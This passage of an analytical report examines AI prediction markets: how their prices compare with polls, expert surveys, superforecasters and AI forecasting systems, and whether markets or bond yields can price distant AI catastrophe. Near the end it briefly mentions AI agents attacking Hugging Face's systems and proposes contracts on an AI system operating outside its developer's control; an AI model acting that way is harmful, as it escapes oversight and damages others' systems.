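| Three months | 8 of 12 (67%) | 0.22 |

The simple forecast would have scored slightly worse in practice, because nobody knew the percentages in advance. Even so, a market that scored 0.12 a month ahead would have added almost no information beyond the observation that leaders tend to stay in front.

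The hard months to predict were February 2026, when Anthropic overtook Google, and October, when Google overtook Anthropic. If the eventual winner's price was already high a month before each change, traders knew something that the ranking at the time didn't show, and if it was low, they were mostly following the current leader. Polymarket keeps its past prices, so a researcher could check this in an afternoon, but two changes of leader are far too few to show whether the market predicts them well.

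A proper study would also have to decide in advance which prices to count. If the GPT-6 contract paid out, its 11 a.m. bid of 19 cents would score 0.66, and its mid-afternoon price of 88 cents on the same day would score 0.01. In the April "best model" market, Accrue showed 25 outcomes, including 12 that nobody had traded, some of them placeholders for models that might appear later. The site displayed each of those 12 at 50%. The 13 traded outcomes added up to a sensible 101%, but a program that collected all 25 prices would get a total of 701%.

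### Are these the right questions?

The best argument for AI milestone markets is that they provide a public forecast that people have bet money on and that changes as soon as news arrives. The Astra contract shows that this can work. Hari's panel put the chance of a release before October at 83.5%, while traders, who risked 98 cents if they were wrong, were almost certain.

An Asterisk article argues that the AI markets are too low in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. Many cover only a week, and Arena measures what users like rather than how well models do on objective tasks. The author created Google's current internal prediction market, was a senior manager at Metaculus, and says he wants prediction markets to succeed. He also has a conflict of interest, because he runs a company that provides AI forecasters, which compete with prediction markets. But the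 rules and payouts of the "best model" contracts support his criticism.

His estimate of the money involved is harder to accept. Using data up to March 2026, he puts the volume of betting on which labs will have the top models at $25 million. DeFi Rate's figures for Polymarket alone add up to about $110 million from August 2025 to February 2026. He may have left out some of these contracts, or the two sources may count volume differently.

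Even on DeFi Rate's figures, AI accounts for a tiny share of trading. The two "best model" contracts for July 2026 had $9.9 million in volume, about $1 of every $5,000 that the two exchanges handled that month. Astral Codex Ten reported in January that sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Asterisk puts the sports share at Kalshi at roughly 90%.

Sports betting could help the AI markets by paying for the exchanges' software and attracting traders who later try other subjects. Asterisk's author used entertaining questions to attract traders at Google. He sees little sign so far that sports betting is having this effect, because the median volume of the markets he considers useful has fallen since its peak around the 2024 election.

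Astral Codex Ten suggests that exchanges may not offer contracts on the most important questions. Its examples include whether the AI bubble will burst, whether making models larger will lead to AGI, and whether AI will be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such contracts would take years to settle or would need rules that nobody has managed to write.

A contract could fall between those questions and next week's Arena ranking. For example, a contract on whether any model will reach a stated score on a fixed version of an independent test six months from now would at least pay out based on something a model can do. Polymarket's FrontierMath contract was close to this, but its trading volume was $34,665, about a thousandth of what the exchange's "best model" contract attracted in December 2025.

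## Do markets forecast AI better than experts do?

Nobody knows yet whether markets forecast AI better than experts, because the two have rarely forecast the same AI question at the same time. In controlled experiments on geopolitical questions, market prices and well-designed polls were about equally accurate, and recruiting better forecasters helped more than switching between markets and polls. Experts have a mixed record on AI, and none of the large studies of prediction markets gives a score for AI contracts to compare with that record.

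### Markets against polls

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania, used its thousands of volunteers to compare forecasting methods.

For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events by either trading in a market or stating probabilities in a poll. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll answers. But when the researchers combined the answers with a better formula, team polls beat the market, by the most at the start of long-running questions. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes that the comparison left out the project's superforecasters, the top 2% of its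 participants, so their skill can't explain the result.

The formula drops old forecasts, gives more weight to people who have been accurate before, and then pushes the average away from 50%. If the weighted average is p, the final forecast is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This last step is needed because each person leaves room for what she doesn't know, even though someone else in the group may know it. The step is a crude substitute for sharing information. In the earlier example of the late shipment and the renewed lease, both traders say 50%, so the formula also gives 50%.

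The project's researchers then compared prices with the traders' own beliefs. They had 535 people trade on 113 questions and asked each of them, before every order, how likely the event was. The prices and the poll therefore came from the same people with the same information. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 2, so answering 50% every time scores 0.5. Halving these scores makes them comparable with the others in this report.

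| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on accurate people | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

The gap between 0.210 and 0.227 could be due to chance. Averaging the price with the final poll forecast beat the price alone on 85% of the questions, which is a more reliable finding. The traders must have known things that the price did not reflect.

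This experiment also bears directly on thin markets. The researchers fitted an equation to the difference between the two scores on each day:

price score − belief score = −0.042 + 0.197s + 0.014m

Here s is the bid-ask spread in dollars, on a contract that pays one dollar, and m is the number of months until the question settles. A positive result means the beliefs were more accurate than prices. With a one-cent spread, prices are more accurate in roughly the last three months. With the 11-cent spread of the Arena-score contract in April, they would be more accurate only in the last six weeks. Most of the questions were open for a few months at most, so the equation may not hold for longer contracts.

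Earlier studies that found no harm from wide spreads, or even a benefit, had trouble separating the effect of thin trading from the effect of easy questions. Comparing a market's price with its traders' beliefs largely avoids that problem, because both forecasts concern the same question on the same day. The spreads weren't assigned at random, though, so something else about the questions with wide spreads could explain the pattern.

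### Who forecasts matters more

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, repeated the contest with superforecasters on one side and ordinary volunteers on the other. The scores cover 136 questions and again run from 0 to 2:

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

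Superforecasters did better than the larger groups by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. The difference between markets and polls was a third as large and could easily be chance. The superforecasters were not a random sample of the volunteers, and most of the experienced ones chose the poll, so the comparison between 0.173 and 0.156 isn't a controlled experiment.

The first row is the encouraging one for thin markets, because a market with 122 good traders beat one with 404 ordinary traders. In the previous season, the researchers had also randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to an ordinary order book or to Hanson's automated market maker. The market maker was more accurate over 147 questions, and its advantage seemed largest when few people were trading.

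Like thin AI markets, these markets had few traders, wide spreads and months to run. Their incentives differed because traders used play money and competed for places on a leaderboard. They also had few people who could know an answer in advance, as an AI company's employees might in an AI market.

Participants in the polls updated their forecasts for months and received regular scores, whereas surveys of AI experts usually ask each person once and report the median. That median is closer to the plain average, which was less accurate than the market.

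### The tournament of 2022

The best-known test of expert forecasts on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened on four AI benchmarks:

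| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But these four misses are weaker evidence than they look, because the outcomes may not be independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500, which would favor the experts by a factor of 65.

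The outcomes were not independent, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they were as closely linked as possible, any surprise large enough to produce the least likely outcome would also produce the other three. The chance of all four would then be the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results would still favor the experts, but by a factor of less than four. The right figure is somewhere between the extremes of full independence and the closest possible link, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how the forecasters thought the outcomes were related.

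Another reason for caution is that experts may generally expect faster progress in their own fields, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. On the climate questions, domain experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more.

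Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that nothing would change or a rule that current trends would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Anyone who reports that a market forecasts AI progress well should therefore first compare its accuracy with the trend rule's.

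People's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so the researchers could not use the results to decide whose long-term views to trust.

### The forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports more flattering results from a later survey. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media, its newsletter and personal contacts. Most claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The group resembled interested and worried members of the public more than a panel of senior experts.

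Epoch AI scored the median answers:

| Question | Level given at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
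| OpenAI raises its cyber risk level to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical and biological risk level to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| OpenAI raises its autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
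| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents' forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. The median probabilities for the three risk levels Epoch could score had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, but three related questions are far too few to judge any forecaster by.

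Lucky timing partly explains the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast, which looks like the survey's best. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model's 24% score already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave much higher answers, and the 40% median combines both groups. A market price would have jumped on the announcement, and a reader could have seen the forecasts before and after it.

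Faulty problems may partly explain the forecasting miss on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch doubted that they had held scores down, and put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59% of those audited, or about 16% of the full set, had tests that reject correct solutions.

The survey also had the same trouble as milestone contracts with rules for settling questions. OpenAI changed its system of risk levels in April 2025, and AI Digest wrote that it wouldn't be able to settle the chemical and biological question. Epoch later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition.

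The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The companies' revenue grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, but correcting it to about $6.4 billion wouldn't have fixed the forecast, because tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

### Dates for AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive attract more attention than benchmark forecasts but are much harder to check. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasts put the arrival of a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The panel answers a survey, and Metaculus pools probabilities from people who compete for accuracy scores,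 so neither is a market.

The Metaculus crowd's forecast is some 15 years earlier than the experts', but the two groups were answering different questions, so the gap doesn't show that the crowd is more optimistic. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much definitions can matter. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The 69-year difference came from the wording and from whether the question required companies to put the machines to work.

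Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on thresholds like those on Metaculus shortened from about 50 years to about five. They consider the move toward earlier dates a stronger signal because surveys, markets and models based on computing power all show it. That agreement should count for less because the forecasters have all seen the same impressive models come out. The shift also suggests that the older forecasts were poor, but it doesn't establish that the new ones are accurate. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the field has few settled forecasts for checking anyone's calibration.

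### The same question on the same day

A fair comparison would ask a market and experts the same question at the same time, with the same resolution rule and access to the same information. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* sets out nearly these conditions for comparing people with AI systems. The conditions are sensible, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services.

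Such pairs are hard to find for AI. Asterisk's author wanted to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold and Metaculus on all subjects, and found too few questions in common. The closest cases already described in this report are these:

| Subject | Market | Other forecasters | Do the questions match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases Astra before October 2026 | 98% to 99% on Kalshi, 2 September | 83.5% from six AI models, same day | Yes |
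| OpenAI calls it GPT-6, if it releases it in time | 89%, implied by two Kalshi prices | 39% from the same AI models | Nearly |
| FrontierMath | 66% on Polymarket for an OpenAI score of at least 60% by June 2026 | AI Digest median of 40% for the best score by December 2025 | No, different dates and companies |
| AGI | 44% on Kalshi for an OpenAI announcement before 2030 | Median of 2050 from the expert panel | No, different events |

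Only the first two rows allow a comparison, and it is between a market and AI systems, not human experts. The market was closer both times. But the GPT-6 contract had traded at 17 cents on the morning of the same day, and at that price the AI forecast of 39% would have been closer. Two questions about one product launch can't show which method is better, especially when the result depends on what time of day the market price is taken.

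The last two rows shouldn't count as evidence for either markets or experts, because someone could believe both that OpenAI will announce AGI in 2029 and that the panel's definition won't be met until 2050.

On subjects other than AI, one useful data set compares forecasters with markets on the same questions. In July 2024, ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave 39 superforecasters a list of questions along with prices from ten days earlier. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that on the 57 resolved questions from markets and forecasting platforms, the superforecasters' median scored 0.083 and the current prices scored 0.100, on a scale of 0 to 1 where lower is better. The superforecasters did better even though the prices used for scoring were more recent than the ones they had seen. This was a single round, and some of the figures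 counted as prices came from Metaculus and another platform without trading. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that people's stated judgments can improve on a price.

### What each method offers

Cost and speed also matter when choosing a forecasting method. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports paying $8 for an AI system to research a question for five minutes, and estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

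| | Prediction market | Expert survey | Superforecaster team | AI forecasting system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, if people are trading | Weeks or months | Weeks | Minutes |
| Cost | Free to read, but may need a subsidy | Staff and experts' time | Tens of thousands of dollars | A few dollars |
| Horizon | Strongest in the last weeks | Any, but distant answers are hard to score | Best tested within a year | Best tested within a year |
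| Reasons | None | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, with sources |
| Incentive | Profit | Mostly reputation | Pay, scores and reputation | Its developer profits from trading or sales |
| Independence | Everyone sees the price | People answer separately but read the same news | Members discuss their views | Systems often share models and sources |

Written reasons help show why forecasters expected what they did. Outsiders could only guess why the price of the GPT-6 contract jumped, but Epoch could look for the cause of the Cybench miss in what respondents had written. Many had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny. A government official who reads that explanation can judge whether the same mistake affects other forecasts of dangerous capabilities.

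Markets have an advantage over expert surveys when news breaks and traders are paying attention. A contract that goes weeks without a trade loses that advantage, and its outdated price may mislead people more than a survey that shows its date, because the price looks current.

The incentives are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. A trader loses money by being wrong, while a researcher loses almost nothing by answering a survey carelessly. But a safety researcher may spend an afternoon on a question about AI risk because she cares about the answer, and a likely profit of ten cents is too small to make a trader spend that long on a contract.

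### Machines that forecast

The newest competitors are AI systems that search for information, reason about it and produce a probability, often by running a general model many times. One founder told Astral Codex Ten's author that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The author believes him but gives no trading records. Founders whose systems lost money also have less reason to discuss their results at conferences, so successes are more likely to be reported.

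Results from public contests are more modest. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, humans took the top two places and an AI system came third. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the gap had probably closed.

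Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Many of the AI systems also see a market price before they answer, a problem that matters more for thin markets. Dominus examined 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price the forecaster had been shown. None were demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests.

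The Institute's own baseline runs show how much the models rely on the market price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and answering 50% every time scores about 50. Repeating the price would have scored about 71. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint from Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of the same test and finds no improvement as models got larger.

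AI systems might still be useful in thin markets despite those results. Dominus doesn't separate heavily traded contracts from rarely traded ones, and many of the prices were already close to zero or one, which left little room for improvement. If nobody has traded a contract for three weeks, an AI system that reads today's news might easily forecast the outcome better than the price does.

Cheap research could also partly solve the incentive problem. Under Hanson's market maker, an $8 forecast that moved a sensible estimate from 50% to 80% or 20% would pay for itself if the sponsor risked $29. For the $100,000 study, the sponsor would have to risk about $360,000. A foundation could afford to risk $29 on each of hundreds of AI milestones.

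The catch is that buying more AI forecasts may add very little. Suppose that several systems make errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two systems' errors is r. The average of n forecasts is then as reliable as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With six systems and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2 independent forecasters. If the correlation were 0.2, it would be three. Systems built on the same few commercial models, searching the same websites, could well be nearer the first case. When Astral Codex Ten's author asked two companies' systems whether colds would become half as common by 2040, they answered 7% and 8.8%. The agreement is reassuring only if they didn't reach those numbers in the same way.

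The GPT-6 contract shows how a shared error could affect a price, because the six AI models had all relied on public posts that didn't mention the name. If they had traded on their own estimates that morning, they would have pushed the 17-cent price up, toward the truth. In the afternoon, they would have pushed the 88-cent price down, and a human who knew the name would have had to spend money to undo it. Programs that deferred to the price would have avoided the afternoon error, but they wouldn't have helped correct the morning price.

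Human forecasters also copy market prices. One superforecaster on ForecastBench wrote that the current market price of 36% seemed about right. If AI systems and human forecasters both start from a thin market's price, and traders in that market then consult their forecasts, one person's guess can lead the market, the AI systems and the human forecasters to the same number.

A sponsor could test whether AI systems add information to market prices by having them forecast neglected contracts twice, first without seeing the price and then with it. If the average of the price and the first forecast scored better than the price alone, the systems would be adding information. The second forecast would show whether they could still do so after seeing the price.

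## Can a market price distant or catastrophic AI risk?

Some AI risks are much easier for a market to price than others. A contract on whether an AI company will report a serious security breach by December settles within months, so traders can price it much as they price a model release. A contract on whether AI will cause $100 billion of damage before 2032 ties up their money for years. A contract on human extinction could never pay the traders who predicted it correctly. Deep markets, such as the one for government bonds, avoid some of these problems, but economists disagree about whether expectations of powerful AI should raise or lower bond prices.

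### Waiting five years for a dollar

Suppose a contract pays $1 in five years if AI has caused a disaster of that size. Traders pay the full price upfront and earn no interest on it. Elsewhere they can earn 4% a year, which turns 82.2 cents into a dollar over five years (1/1.04⁵ = 0.822).

A trader who puts the chance of the disaster at 5% expects a yes contract to pay five cents in five years. That is worth 0.05 × 82.2 = 4.1 cents today, so she buys yes only below about 4 cents. She expects a no contract to pay 95 cents, worth 0.95 × 82.2 = 78.1 cents today. She buys a no contract only if it costs less than that, which means yes must cost more than 21.9 cents.

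When yes trades anywhere between 4 and 22 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 5% does better by leaving her money in the bank. At 20 cents, she thinks the price is four times too high but still doesn't bet against it. Another trader who puts the chance at 25% would pay up to 20.5 cents, and could hold the price at 20 cents while a thousand traders who agree on 5% don't trade.

More generally, let d be today's value of a dollar at settlement. A trader with belief q buys yes below qd and no when yes is above 1 − (1 − q)d. The gap between those prices is 1 − d, whatever she believes. For a belief of 5%:

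| Time to settlement | She buys yes below | She bets against it above |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.0¢ | 5.3¢ |
| One year | 4.8¢ | 8.7¢ |
| Two years | 4.6¢ | 12.2¢ |
| Five years | 4.1¢ | 21.9¢ |
| Ten years | 3.4¢ | 35.8¢ |

Selling early rarely makes the trade worthwhile. After a year, a buyer who shared the trader's view would pay at most 81.2 cents for a "no" contract that had cost the trader 80 cents, a return of 1.5%.

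The cost of waiting mostly raises the prices of unlikely events, because betting against a long shot takes more money than betting on it. If the true chance is 20%, buying yes at 18 cents returns 11% on average, while buying no when yes is at 22 cents costs 78 cents and returns less than 3%. Maresca describes a 2012 model by Antweiler in which this imbalance moves prices toward 50%. Page and Clemen (2013) found that pattern in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange. More than 100 days before settlement, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points. Some of that error may have come from the difficulty of forecasting distant events rather than the cost of waiting.

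### Interest on open positions

Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. In February 2026, Maresca put the rates at 3.25% on Kalshi and 4% on Polymarket.

In the five-year example, 4% interest would fix the problem almost completely. If the contract's price stayed constant, the interest would exactly replace what the trader could have earned in a bank, and she would bet against the disaster at any price above 5 cents. With 3.25% interest, she would do so above 8.7 cents. But if her alternative were a stock fund that she expected to return 10% a year, she would bet against it only above about 30 cents, even with 4% interest. The exchanges also pay interest on a position's current value, so a trader whose $500 position falls to $250 then earns half as much interest.

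Maresca simulated 400 markets because no real market long enough to test these policies had settled by the time of the study. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played all ten traders in each market. Each trader had $10,000 and was told to be moderately or highly tolerant of risk. The event they bet on had a true probability of 5% or 95%, and each trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability. After ten rounds of trading, the traders could put their remaining cash into a safe investment or a risky one.

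| Simulated market | Average error in final price | Share of wealth in contracts | Final bid-ask spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles in four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% | 1.3¢ |
| Settles in two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% | 2.7¢ |
| Settles in two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% | 2.3¢ |

The longer wait added only 0.7 percentage points of error, compared with about six in an extended version of Antweiler's model, and interest removed 83% of the increase. Interest had a much larger effect on how much money the traders committed and a smaller effect on the spread, which stayed well above its level in the four-day markets.

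This is reasonable evidence that paying interest attracts money to long contracts, but weaker evidence that a five-year contract on AI risk would be accurate. The simulated traders received good information for free, and it all pointed to nearly the same number, whereas real traders would have to research a question on which experts differ widely. Maresca also left out cautious traders because they had rarely taken part in pilot runs, yet they are the traders a long wait is most likely to keep out of a real market.

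### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Interest also can't correct for the way a disaster changes the value of money. Suppose that an AI disaster would halve every trader's wealth but leave the exchange able to pay. With the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed, an extra dollar would then be worth twice as much as it is now. Ignoring the wait, a trader who puts the chance at 5% would pay up to

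(0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) = 9.5 cents

for a yes contract. The extra 4.5 cents is a risk premium.

Extinction has the opposite effect. A yes contract is worth nothing if held to the end, because nobody would be left to collect, while a no contract pays in every future in which anyone can spend money. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% therefore has the same financial reason to sell yes contracts as someone who puts it at 0.1%.

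The price might not fall to zero, however. Some people might buy yes to make a point, or in the hope of reselling it when others become more frightened. Savings are worthless after extinction too, so a trader only needs to compare a no contract with a bank account in the futures where people survive. If it pays no interest, a five-year no contract is worth 82.2 cents to her, whatever she believes about AI, so she will sell yes only above 17.8 cents. A price of 15 cents could therefore last for years without reflecting anyone's estimate of extinction.

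### Paying the pessimist first

People can bet on extinction if the optimist pays first. The optimist gives the pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in five years if humanity is still here. Suppose both discount future money at 4% a year, so that without any risk they would value $100 now and $121.67 in five years equally. If the pessimist puts the chance of extinction at 20%, she should accept a repayment of up to 121.67 / 0.8 = $152. If the optimist puts it at 1%, he needs at least 121.67 / 0.99 = $123. If they agree on $140, an onlooker could infer that the pessimist's estimate is at least 13% and the optimist's is at most 13%.

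The bet benefits her only if she spends the $100 before the catastrophe. If she saved it and everyone survived, she would have $121.67 and owe $140. But once she has spent it, he has to trust her to repay. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that she won't, he needs her to promise about $137 even though he thinks extinction is very unlikely. A repayment of $140 might therefore mostly reflect the risk that she won't repay.

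Exchanges normally handle this problem by requiring collateral. Here collateral would defeat the purpose, because a pessimist who deposits $140 to guarantee repayment has less to spend than she had before the bet. Early repayment can work between two people who trust each other, but it is hard to turn into a public market with a useful price.

### Contracts on warning signs

Traders could instead bet on events that might come before a catastrophe and leave people alive to collect, such as an AI system operating outside its developer's control for a week. The chance of a catastrophe is then

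P(catastrophe) = P(warning) × P(catastrophe | warning) + P(no warning) × P(catastrophe | no warning)

A market can supply only P(warning). If that were reliably priced at 20% and one warning in twenty led to extinction, this route would contribute 1% to the total risk. If half of warnings did, it would contribute 10%. No contract could settle which fraction is right, because a contract on extinction after a warning has the same payout problem as any other contract on extinction. The fraction would have to come from experts, and their short-term forecasting records haven't shown whose estimates of existential risk to trust.

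The price of a warning contract can also rise while the danger falls. If traders expect a moderate accident to frighten governments into adopting strict rules, a higher chance of such an accident could reduce the chance of a catastrophe. And even perfect pricing of warning signs would give no notice of a catastrophe that came without them.

These contracts are still the most practical alternative to a bet on extinction. They can settle within months, they pay in money people can use, and the accidents they cover are worth forecasting for their own sake. Their resolution rules would need care, because most of the evidence about such accidents comes from the companies involved. A contract that pays when a company reports an accident would become cheaper if companies became more secretive.

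### The interest rate as a forecast

Expectations of a catastrophe can also change the prices of ordinary assets before it happens, so a trader could profit while she could still spend the money. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that enjoyable consumer goods might become more expensive as people rushed to spend their wealth, and that interest rates would be high before either a good or a disastrous outcome.

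Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop the argument about interest rates. In the blog post that came before the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from a standard equation:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect to die, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders.

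With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, an expected rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would also add about two percentage points. But the American 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had been below zero in March. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake. Anyone who believed investors were mistaken could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety. The loan would work as an early-repayment bet, with lenders in the optimist's position.

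Their evidence is much better for growth than for extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth, though the periods overlap and many other things were changing. They found almost no direct evidence on extinction, so they turned to studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

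Even if the equation is right, the interest rate can't distinguish expected growth from extinction risk. With σ = 1, a rise of three percentage points could mean three points of extra growth or a 3% yearly chance of extinction. Share prices don't solve this. Chow and colleagues point out that a high price for an AI company's shares can reflect only the good outcome, and that even safe AI could lower share prices by raising interest rates.

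Economists also disagree about whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper by Maresca, in which the safe interest rate falls close to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) explain that rates could fall if AI makes shareholders rich but threatens other people's wages. People who rely on safe bonds may then expect to be poorer even as the economy booms, and save more. Fear of a disaster that people would survive may also lower rates, because people save to prepare for it.

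### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around major AI model releases. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Yields on some long-term US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points around these dates and were still lower six weeks later.

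To check whether this was chance, they measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number in each year. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance would produce a change this large about 4% of the time within 15 trading days of a release, and 13% of the time within 30.

They then split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasts for the arrival of general AI had moved earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected faster progress, with no significant change around the other 13. Expectations of faster progress therefore went with lower interest rates, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies.

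Taken literally, a simple model implies that each release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, those figures add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. It is hard to believe that investors became that much less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of abundance, because AI kept improving. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible.

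They also tested whether extinction could be the whole explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. For longer-term bonds, the ratio did change, so beliefs about futures in which the bonds still have value must have changed too.

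Yields could have fallen for other reasons. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions whether lower yields mean that investors expect less growth. Andrews and Farboodi report that its contributors argue that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the cost of insuring five-year American government debt barely changed around the releases.

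Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models to the sample, bringing it to 47. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's central result. Both samples are small, and investors may care more about who profits from a model than about what it can do.

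Government bonds are about as liquid as any asset in the world, which solves several problems of thin contracts. Nobody can shift the yield for weeks with a $16 trade, as Rasooly and Rozzi typically did with contract prices on Manifold. The bonds pay interest, and a fund can trade enough of them to pay for serious research. But yields depend on inflation, public debt and everything else that affects the economy, while a thin contract would at least be about a specific AI accident. Researchers needed dozens of releases to find a movement of 0.1 points, so an outsider has little chance of reading investors' view of a single accident from that week's yield.

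### The summer of 2026

Events between July and September 2026 offered a chance to see whether contract prices respond to AI risk. AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then slowed the release of its Astra model because of cyber risks and paused some of its training. Published chip rents were too coarse to show any effect of the pauses.

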